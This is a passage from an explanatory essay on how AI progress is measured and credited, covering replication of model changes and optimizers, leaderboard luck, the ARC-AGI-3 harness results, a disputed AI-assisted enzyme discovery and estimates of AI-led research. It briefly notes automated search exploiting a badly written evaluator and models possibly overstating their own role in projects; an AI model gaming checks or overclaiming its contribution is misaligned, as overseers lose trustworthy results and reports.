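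Researchers disagree about whether identical settings make a comparison fair. Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful change should work without special tuning. This requirement makes sense for engineers adding a change to an existing system, but it disadvantages methods that need unusual settings. A study that uses identical settings measures how easily a change transfers, and the change may perform better with a recipe built around it.

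In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 further changes, mostly newer ones, in models with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unchanged model three times to measure the noise, and found a standard deviation of 0.21 points in the average score on 12 tests. Twelve changes moved the average by more than twice that amount, six upward and six downward, and the other seven had smaller effects.

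With 19 comparisons, some apparent successes are likely to be luck. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 19 passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the 5% threshold by 19, which left only two gains, of 0.9 and 0.7 points. When they trained models of 3 billion parameters with the change that had the smaller gain, the calculations broke down partway through training in all three attempts.

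All seven promising changes that the team managed to train at 3 billion parameters beat the unchanged model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best of them had ranked only seventh at the smaller size. The unchanged model ran just once at the larger size, so an unlucky run would have inflated all seven gains. But the gains are at least four times the noise measured at the smaller size, so luck probably doesn't explain them entirely. A threshold strict enough to exclude false successes also excludes some small real improvements.

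The choice of measure also affects which methods researchers keep. Replacing the standard formula for attention with one called sigmoid attention raised prediction error by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. A team that selected methods by prediction error alone would have thought this change nearly harmless.

### Optimizers

Several teams have proposed replacements for the optimizer AdamW and claimed that these train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, retested ten of them with models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that helped. They then fitted formulas to these results to choose settings for the largest models.

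AdamW performed much better than earlier comparisons had suggested. Many researchers had taken its settings from OpenAI's published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW nearly twice as fast, as large a gain as researchers had claimed for several new optimizers. No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast and no longer improved test scores. Models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15, and those trained with Muon, a leading new optimizer, averaged 66.98.

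The decline with size may itself reflect imperfect tuning. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when their settings were suitably adjusted for model size. Wen and colleagues confirmed with a full search that their own formula for choosing settings worked for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. If it worked less well for Muon, they would have underestimated Muon at that size. The two studies agree that a twofold gain is too high an estimate for small models, but disagree on whether the gain shrinks as models grow. At least one large commercial model, Kimi K2, was trained with a variant of Muon, so some developers evidently think it is worth using.

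### Leaderboards

Public leaderboards are contests with many entrants and a limited number of questions, so the winner's curse applies to them. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks and 173 entries, each a model with its harness. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the entries on those tasks, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. They averaged this gap over 5,000 draws and scaled it down because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy than scores on 268.

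The two entries tied for first place scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues think is 0.9 points too high. Thirteen entries were too close together to rank with confidence. In 2025 the record rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may still be real improvements, because the record before each one also contained some luck, and part of the error cancels. For the same reason, luck probably accounts for no more than about 0.9 points of the total rise over the year. The inflation matters much more for deciding which developer is ahead than whether models have improved.

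Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues tested their correction by choosing the leader on half the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Longer tests would also reduce the inflation, but slowly, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Cutting it from 0.9 points to 0.1 would take 81 times as many tasks, or about 40,500.

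Any such correction assumes that all the scores are available. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers, and which let some developers withhold scores. Meta privately tested 27 versions there in a single month before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the top score would have been about two standard deviations of noise above their true level. The versions presumably differed in quality, so picking the top scorer may also have found a better model, but readers who saw only the published score could not separate the two effects.

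Developers could also train their models on data from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved at what Arena users ask for, though perhaps not at much else, and the improvement came from people who had typed questions and voted for free. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclose this.

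### New test images for ImageNet

For years, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures and kept the designs that scored best. If luck and overfitting explained most of this progress, the gains should disappear on a new test. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet and a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures closely. Scores fell significantly, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order.

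In the example of 100 variants, where luck and quality contribute equally to the scores, each point of lead on the first test is worth only half a point on the second. But Recht's team found that each point of improvement on the old pictures brought more than one point on the new ones. Later models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old pictures, yet their scores dropped less than those of earlier models. The general drop must therefore have another main cause, such as the new pictures being slightly harder.

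This result is compatible with the disappointing ones. Differences among ImageNet models were evidently large compared with the noise, so the formula for the real lead implies that most of the gain should last. Changes to the transformer often differ by a few tenths of a point, so luck makes up much more of the apparent gain. The two kinds of study also test different claims. Testing on new pictures can confirm that a newer classifier is better, but it can't show whether the architecture, the tuning or the larger training budget made the difference. Melis and Musgrave found gains that had been credited to the wrong cause, which Recht's method would have missed.

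### Publication and hardware

Selection continues after an experiment ends, because researchers usually publish what worked. Suppose 100 teams each test a different idea, and 10 of the ideas are good. If a test detects 80% of good ideas and mistakenly passes 5% of useless ones, the teams will report about eight true successes and four or five false ones. More than a third of the published advances would be wrong, even if every team had been honest and careful. A reader can't calculate this share from the published papers, because they don't show how many ideas failed.

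Developers correct some of these errors when they choose what to use. Narang and colleagues note that few of the changes they tested had been widely adopted. Two that did well in their experiments, the SwiGLU activation function and RMS normalization, are now part of the standard design that Zhao's team used as its baseline. Gundlach's ablations also showed a small gain from each, so developers kept improvements that were small but apparently real.

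But developers can adopt only what runs well on their equipment. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not the better idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the success of deep learning after AlexNet as an example of fast progress on an approach that suited graphics chips. It warns that chips built for transformers could hold back alternatives that might be better in the long run, such as text diffusion models.

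The replication studies contain small examples of this. Wen's team used 128 Google chips, which work efficiently only when a model processes a large batch of text before each parameter update. Semenov and colleagues, in a comparison from about the same time, mostly used one to eight Nvidia chips and much smaller batches. The two teams ranked the optimizers Muon and Mars in opposite orders, with Wen's team placing Muon higher. Wen and colleagues think the difference in batch size explains most of the disagreement. Software can have the same effect. Product key memory, a design that Narang and colleagues tested, improved on the ordinary transformer but ran at a fourteenth of its speed because their software handled it inefficiently.

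*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. If so, today's chips partly reflect the success of earlier ideas, and the transformer's advantage includes years of work by chip designers. A comparison on current machines then couldn't show whether a neglected design would have beaten the transformer with the same support.

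### Automated search

Programs can now carry out much of the trial and selection. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves computer code by a process loosely modelled on evolution. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct, high-ranking programs return to the population. The system also preserves some variety so the search does not settle too early on one approach.

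The program thus selects which versions to keep, but people decide what counts as success. They write the instructions, supply a first working program and usually provide the evaluator. This can be most of the labour. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months refining what they asked for, because they discovered some constraints only after seeing AlphaEvolve's results. The language model that proposes the changes also learned to program largely from code people had written.

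An exact evaluator removes the winner's curse. For example, if an evaluator checks without error whether a geometric arrangement has a certain property, the best arrangement will keep its score every time it is rechecked. Search can still exploit a badly written evaluator, for instance by finding a solution that satisfies the stated rules but not the intended ones. When the score comes from a benchmark or a short training run, luck affects it again, and an automated search may try thousands of variants.

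The replication studies tested three products of earlier automated searches. The NAS design did well on Penn Treebank, the dataset used to select it, but on a second dataset its perplexity was 69.8, worse than the LSTM's 65.9. The Evolved Transformer, found by a search that started with the ordinary transformer, had a slightly higher prediction error than the original in Narang's tests. Lion, an optimizer found by searching over possible formulas, performed about as well as AdamW in Wen's experiments. Each search produced a working design close to the best that people had made, but the gains did not carry over well to new conditions.

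Others can reproduce at least part of what AlphaEvolve does. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The two systems did not have the same computing budget, and the newer one had known results to aim for. Still, the result suggests that much of AlphaEvolve's ability comes from a published procedure combined with a capable language model, and less from anything only DeepMind has.

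### What failed trials contribute

In the example with real differences in quality, a team that made 100 variants and kept the best would gain 1.8 points over the typical variant, while a team that made one at random would on average gain nothing. The gain comes from the differences among the variants, so some of them have to turn out worse.

Removing variants one at a time to measure their contributions understates what they contributed together. Without any one of the 99 losers, the team would still have chosen the same winner, so each loser appears to have contributed nothing. Without the winner, the team would have chosen the runner-up and lost only about 0.25 points of real quality on average. The separate losses therefore add up to about 0.25 points, although with just one random variant the team would have lost the full 1.8. Every variant had the same chance of winning before the tests,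 so dividing the gain equally would credit each with 0.018 points.

Failed trials also cost money, and Ai2's figure for the cost of Olmo 3 leaves out most of it. A compute multiplier likewise compares only the final training runs, leaving out the compute used to find the better method. A method that halves a developer's compute may have taken hundreds of trial runs to find, some at other companies or at universities. Once someone publishes it, every later developer gets the saving without repeating the search.

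However, a failed trial contributes to later systems only if somebody learns from it. Narang's and Zhao's lists of changes that did not help can save other teams the cost of testing those changes. A company that keeps such a result private can still use it to guide its own research, but a competitor may spend as much money repeating the failed trial.

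## Whether a capability belongs to the system or to its developers

Many people helped make chatbots good at writing job applications, but who or what has that ability is a separate question. Some scholars think a model only gives its user access to what other people know. Others would compare it to a graduate, who has her skills regardless of who taught her. One can also treat the model as its developer's instrument, much as a chess program displays its programmers' understanding of chess. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how well we should expect a system to do on a task nobody prepared it for.

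### Models as access to what others know

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models are a technology for using information that other people have accumulated, rather than intelligent agents in the making. It groups them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. On this account, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers.

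Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who co-wrote the article, explains the reasoning further in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). Shalizi defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from person to person, which includes printing but not the steam engine. A language model qualifies because it is trained to fit the distribution of text that people wrote. A prompt narrows that distribution to text likely to follow the prompt, and the model draws its answer from there. The model can handle prompts that are not in its training text because it also learned which differences between passages to ignore. Shalizi compares models to library card catalogues, which also brought readers into contact with other minds.

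*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) develops the comparison between AI, markets and bureaucracies. All three rely on coarse-grainings, simplified descriptions that keep some features of a complicated situation and discard the rest. The grain market in nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it themselves. The grades also discarded detail, and grain elevator owners profited by mixing good grain with bad until the mixture just qualified for a better grade.

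Farrell and Shalizi describe a language model as a coarse-graining of its corpus. They expect it to do well in common situations and worse in rare or new ones, possibly without any sign that the situation is unfamiliar. They also say that someone with access to both the model and the corpus can trace an answer back to individual authors. *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026) gives an example from Grosse and colleagues in which the source was a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. The doubts about influence functions apply to such traces too, but nobody disputes that the model depends on authors in general.

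A market price draws on the knowledge of many traders, but we don't think the price itself knows anything. If a model is like a price, its abilities belong to the people who wrote its training text. Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who used "intelligence" for what an individual has and "intellect" for the shared stock of knowledge, conventions and symbols that intelligent people have left behind. For example, millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet learn it. Shalizi thinks models offer this stored intellect, not creative intelligence.

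### Origin and possession

Like AI systems, people learn most of what they can do from others. Gökce Sahin describes the "ratchet effect", a term from Tomasello and colleagues (1993) for how human culture preserves existing skills while adding new ones. If an ability belonged to whoever it came from, hardly anyone would have abilities. We say that a surgeon can operate even though she did not invent anaesthesia or the scalpel.

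Farrell and his co-authors are aware of this. Their article starts from human dependence on culture. In a newsletter post with the same title, Farrell (2025) remarks that if models are a mediated relationship with other people's knowledge, "then so too is this article". In his talk, Shalizi describes human culture as "pretty formulaic" and finds nothing wrong with that. So on their own view, the origin of the material can't distinguish a model from a person.

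Farrell and colleagues base their argument more on what people do besides passing things on. People perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and form new goals. Without people who do these things, there would be nothing worth transmitting. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* similarly contrasts children's learning with the fixed statistical summaries that models rely on. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have such capacities. In March 2025 they judged that all existing systems were very far from having them, and that more data and compute would not turn large models into agents. This is a claim about what systems can do, so tests can provide evidence for or against it.

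The premise that models imitate human text fits newer systems less well than older ones. Training on a corpus makes a model imitate the distribution of that text, but reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass a check, whether or not people often wrote such answers. Shalizi notes that developers can deliberately aim at a different distribution and that the possibilities are huge. A description of pretraining therefore no longer covers the whole system, though this doesn't turn a model into an agent.

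A commenter on Farrell's post objected that the article gives no evidence for its category and no clear reason why steam engines fall outside it. Shalizi's definition, published a month later, answers the point about steam engines. But it classifies a technology by its effect on the transmission of ideas, which leaves open what else the technology can do. A schoolteacher, for example, transmits culture and is also an agent.

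One way to separate an ability's origin from its possession is to ask what must be present when someone uses it. A card catalogue is of little use without its library, but the weights of Olmo 3 can answer questions on a computer with no connection to the corpus, to Ai2 or to anyone who wrote a web page. In this sense the model has the ability, as a surgeon keeps hers after her teachers retire. Shalizi could reply that the model contains a blurred copy of the library. That must be true for some answers, and testing the model on tasks whose answers were not in the library would help show how far it is true.

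### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

Ada Lovelace gave an early version of the view that a machine's achievements belong to the people who instruct it. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the machine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

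Alan Turing answered several forms of Ada Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). One form is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain that his own original work did not grow from what he was taught, or from following well-known principles. This reply from culture came 75 years before the article by Farrell and colleagues.

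Another form of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought that people who found this unconvincing were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. That assumption is false, since a person can know the rules of chess and have no idea of the best move. He expected some readers to say that the surprise comes from a creative act by the observer, so the machine deserves no credit for it. He answered that the same would then be true of surprises that come from a person or a book.

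Turing also suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and he expected that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Language models are quite like this. Ai2's staff did not write rules for solving competition problems, and probably could not have. Lovelace's description no longer fits, because developers now get behaviour they would not know how to order step by step.

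Turing removed an objection, but he did not show that any machine had originated anything. Surprise is weak evidence of originality, because a chatbot's proof may surprise a user who has not read the paper it came from. Ruling that out requires knowing what the system had already learned and what its developers had prepared it for.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. Most benchmarks measure only skill, and Chollet objects that developers can raise skill as much as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data.

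Developers can make a program skilled by using prior knowledge or data. A programmer who understands noughts and crosses can write down the right move for every position, and the program will never lose, although it has learned nothing. A program can also play well by finding the most similar position in a large enough collection of recorded games and copying the move. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which beat the world champions in 2019, had practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years, but it could handle fewer than 20 of the game's more than 100 characters.

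Chollet's measure discounts skill that developers bought. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and the averaging over possible courses of training, it is

efficiency on a task = G / (P + E)

Here G is the generalization difficulty, the share of a good solution that the best solution to the training examples does not already contain. P is the share that was in the system before it started learning, and E is the amount of relevant information it received while learning, on the same scale. Suppose two systems reach the same score. For the first, G is 0.6, P is 0.1 and E is 0.2, so G / (P + E) is 2. The second started with most of the solution and practised on examples very close to the test, so its G is 0.1, P is 0.6 and E is 0.4, and the ratio is 0.1. The two systems are equally skilled, but the first got twenty times as much out of what people gave it.

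Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developer too. Suppose a developer expects a certain kind of puzzle and writes a routine for it. The program then solves puzzles it has never seen, but the developer had already worked out how to solve that kind. If a system handles a situation that is new to it and that its developer didn't anticipate, the developer can't have built in the answer. Chollet calls this developer-aware generalization and regards it as the right thing to test.

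The idea needs some extension to apply to language models. The developers of a large model have not read its training corpus, so a problem may be new to all of them and still appear, with its solution, on a web page in the corpus. A fair test has to be new to the people who wrote the corpus too. It is also unclear whether learning starts from the random initial parameters, which makes the trillions of tokens of training text experience, or from the finished model, which makes them prior knowledge. Both experience and prior knowledge are in the denominator of the efficiency measure, so the model looks inefficient either way, at least compared with a person who has read a few thousand books.

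Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because it defines information by the length of the shortest program that would produce a solution, and no general procedure can find that length. A high value would not rule out the developer's contribution, since people design efficient learners. It would show that the developer had built a system that efficiently learns to handle new tasks, and had not simply supplied the answers.

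### One model under two harnesses

Chollet created the ARC-AGI series of tests, which the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts a system into small interactive games without instructions. The system has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. People can solve all of the games. The test comes fairly close to covering the human capacities listed in Farrell and colleagues' article, since a player has to act, observe and revise its idea of how the game works. However, the player doesn't have to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

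The best score when the test was released was 0.5%. In September 2026 ARC Prize reported two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing context. Managing context means deciding which parts of a long history the model keeps in view, for instance by replacing old moves with a summary. OpenAI described the test as saturated. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores and said it was not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

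The model was the same in both runs, so the 37.2-point difference can't be a property of the model. Removing OpenAI's features lowers the score by 37.2 points, but removing the model would lower it by 99.9, because the harness would score nothing without one. It would therefore be wrong to credit the harness with 37% of the result. The Shapley values are 81.3 points for the model and 18.6 for the features, but this calculation still takes the standard harness as given. The model can't play these games without some software to pass it the screen and carry out its moves.

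We usually say that someone who does long division on paper can divide, and we don't give the paper part of the credit, since paper is useful for any subject and contains nothing about division. If OpenAI's features are a general aid to memory, it seems reasonable to say likewise that Astra can solve nearly all the games when it has suitable notes. If the features contain advice about such games, some of the skill is the engineers'. One could test this by trying the same features on long tasks of a completely different kind. If they help just as much there, they are probably a general aid.

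Both results count against the strongest form of the cultural-technology argument. The games behind the scores are not public, so Astra could not have found their solutions in its training text, and a system that only summarized what people had written should have done badly. But "new to the developer" is a matter of degree, because companies had known the format for months and could have built thousands of similar games for practice. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in half a year may reflect better general learning or extensive targeted preparation. A test in an unannounced format would help to separate the two, but only the first time it was used.

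### An enzyme system and who found it

Hidden games have known answers, but in research it may be unclear whether a result is new at all, as a dispute in biology showed in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude, its AI model, had found an uncharacterized system in viruses that infect bacteria, with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a gene-editing tool, was first noticed as a pattern of repeats in DNA.

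*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, gives the technical account. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Researchers usually look for new ones with programs that sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they miss unusual features nobody thought to include. A person reading the sequences might notice those features, but the databases hold billions of sequences. Yoon and colleagues wanted to see whether language models could read them instead.

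Claude was asked to search public databases for interesting, undescribed reverse transcriptases. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that some 950 agents examined more than 200,000 enzymes in about 21 hours, using 210 million tokens, and narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats next to one of the enzymes. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic's scientists then found in laboratory experiments that the repeats gave rise to a set of separate short RNAs. They named the system ART, and its function is still unknown.

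People had contributed a good deal before the search began. Biologists around the world had collected and published the sequences. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 study in the *Journal of Virology* that had already described such an enzyme and the non-coding region beside it in one virus. Claude's contribution was to recognize the repeats, connect them with a neighbouring gene and treat the three parts as a family of systems. According to Anthropic's announcement, the team's work ranges from training Claude in biology to running experiments, so specialists had shaped the model as well as the question. The announcement describes the discovery as made "autonomously", but it also describes a way of working in which agents and people collaborate at every step.

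A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for years. The New York Times first reported this, and The Irish Times republished the story as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes to Claude. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

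Mestre does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he says that either information about his research somehow reached the model or the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He finds the second explanation more plausible. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished work.

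Whose ability it was depends on which explanation is right. If the model had learned about the repeats from Mestre's drafts, the search would be a clear example of what Farrell and Shalizi describe, with Claude mediating between Anthropic and a biologist in Copenhagen who didn't know he was taking part. If it had not, Claude independently found something that was in no published source, and Mestre's earlier work affects who was first but not what the model can do.

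Yoon and colleagues have some evidence that the model noticed the repeats rather than remembering them. The session records show an agent examining the raw sequence and remarking on the repeats, and the researchers link this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Something in training may still have made the model more likely to find such a region interesting. Anthropic could search its training data for Mestre's text, or let an independent auditor do so. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before he first shared the material. If that model also flagged ART, a leak would not be needed to explain the result. A failure would be weaker evidence, because an older model might just be worse at the task.

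Outside experts mostly accept that the agents did something useful, but disagree about how much the people working with them mattered. In the Scripps report, Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real shift, because the system had to use its own judgement about what was interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin describes the agents as very good at grunt work when experts direct them. He points out that the lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Such expertise can enter through small decisions, such as the choice to look at reverse transcriptases, which already reflects a judgement that the field took decades to form.

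Anthropic's next biological result raised the question again. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), drawing on a report by *Science*, describes work on vaults, barrel-shaped particles in animal and plant cells whose purpose nobody knows. Claude helped search a database of 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in 29 large groups of bacteria, four groups of archaea and viruses that infect bacteria. When the researchers put candidate genes into bacteria, fifteen of the genes yielded protein that could be purified, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles.

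Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, told *Science* that the search result was unsurprising because earlier research had suggested it, and that the real advance was the laboratory evidence. Yuzhen Ye, a bioinformatician at Indiana University, thought the work relied on traditional experiments at least as much as on AI. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, found it hard to say how much credit should go to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources.

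A rough calculation helps with Rome's question for the ART search. Even at $50 per million tokens, its 210 million tokens would cost about $10,500, which many university laboratories could afford. Anthropic's wealth therefore mattered less for the search than for training the model, the salaries and the laboratory. It would make sense to credit the model with this ability if an outside group could find systems like ART using the same model and a similar prompt, but if only Anthropic's own biologists could get such results, a good part of the ability would be theirs.

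### Research agents and AI-led work

In both of Anthropic's biology projects, the company judged its own system's success. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used outside judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents could not have learned the answers from the papers. Agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did all the engineering. The papers' original authors assessed the agents' results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome, so the weakness was probably not specific to one model.

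In these cases, people supplied the questions and judged the results, and the agents did nearly everything in between. The agents could carry out a project but did not produce findings that specialists would accept, so the cases help separate two abilities that usually go together in a human researcher. However, there were only two cases, and the original authors may have been hard to please because they had already worked out their own answers. Their judgments would have been more informative if they had also assessed papers by human newcomers to the subject, without knowing which papers were the agents'.

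Laboratories also publish figures for how much of their research is led by AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. On the company's own scale, "led" means that Claude directs a piece of work under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make these ratings.

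Small errors by the raters could have a large effect. If Claude led 15% of the work, and the raters recognized all of that but misclassified 13% of the rest, the measured share would be 26%. A constant error rate cannot explain the rise, because the raters put less than 1% of the work in this category in February. Either the work changed or the way the raters judged it did, for example because newer models describe their own part in a project more confidently and the raters believe them. Human researchers could settle this by rating a sample of projects from both months without seeing the dates.

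Even an accurate figure would measure who directs the work, not what it produces. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did all the engineering, and the authors accepted none of the results. An index of engineering effort would have attributed almost the entire project to the agents. A 26% share also would not show how much progress Anthropic would lose without Claude, since its staff would do some of the work themselves.

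### A form for attributing results

Where these cases went wrong, it was because one name stood for several contributors. In "Claude discovered" and "GPT-6 Astra solved", the name could refer to a set of weights, a product with its software, or a company with its staff. A more useful attribution would specify the model, the harness, the human input and the sense in which the task was new.

| What to state | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Anthropic's enzyme system |
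|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Harness | An ARC Prize harness that uses OpenAI's context management | About 950 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software |
| Human input | The games and the scoring; OpenAI's design of the context management | The aim, the public sequences, specialist training of the model, review and laboratory work |
| Novelty of the task | Unpublished games in a known format | Enzyme published in 2021; repeats apparently unpublished, though a group in Copenhagen reports having found them |

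Written out, the second entry might read, "Mythos 5, running in about 950 Claude Code sessions, noticed a series of repeats beside a known type of enzyme after molecular biologists asked it to look for unusual examples in public databases." Mestre could probably have accepted this wording, and readers can see from it what they would need to repeat the work, though it is less striking than "Claude autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system".

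Novelty needs the most care, because a task can be new to the model, to its developer, to the published literature or to everyone. Astra's games were new to the model but belonged to a type that its developer knew. The repeats were apparently new to the literature but, if Mestre is right, not to everyone. A task only has to be new to the model to show that the model did more than recall an answer. A first discovery has to be new to everyone, and no company can check that by searching published work.

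One objection to the form is that it leaves out most of the people on whom the result depends, including everyone who wrote the corpus. The author list of a scientific paper similarly omits the authors' teachers and the inventors of their instruments. Background that would be the same for almost any result by the same model does not help explain this one. But the form should include contributions specific to the task. If a developer had hired virologists to write exercises about repeats in viral DNA, they would belong under human input, even though their work ended before the search began. Credit for a result is a separate matter from what the corpus authors are owed.

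Anthropic's 26% does not fit the form because it combines thousands of projects with different models, tools and amounts of supervision. The figure would be more useful to outsiders if the company published a random sample of the projects, with the four items filled in for each. They could then see whether "led" usually means that Claude chose what to investigate, as the agents partly did in the enzyme search, or that it carried out a plan it was given.

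## Measuring the ecosystem as a whole

An attribution form covers one result at a time. Someone could fill in a hundred forms without noticing that all the results came from versions of the same base model, or that the models fail on the same questions. Finding these ecosystem-wide patterns requires data on many models and contributors at once.

### Dependence

In *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a map in which every dataset, model and application is a point, and an arrow runs from each input to whatever depends on it. The first version, which they compiled by hand from public documents, had 262 points, about half of them models, and 356 arrows. Anyone who finds a fault in a dataset can follow the arrows to every product it might affect. But compiling the map by hand is slow, and developers release far more models than a small team can read about.

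Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected the records of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). A developer who uploads an adapted model can add a tag that names its parent, and these tags link models into family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

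Laufer and colleagues studied what passes from parent to child by comparing the models' tags, which give details such as licence, languages and task. Relatives had more similar tags than random pairs did, but two children of one parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, so developers must tend to change models in the same direction. They narrow the range of languages, usually to English, and often choose a more permissive licence, sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's terms. A parent's description is also, on average, about twice as long as its child's. Information about who contributed to a model can therefore disappear as other people adapt it.

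Tags are a poor guide to ability, since two models with identical tags may differ greatly in what they can do. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, tested whether family links help to predict scores. They gave each model u a list of numbers m and each question i a list x, and estimated the chance of a correct answer as

σ(m_u · x_i)

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. They fitted the lists to known results, but added a penalty for differences between relatives:

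½ Σ A_uv |m_u − m_v|²

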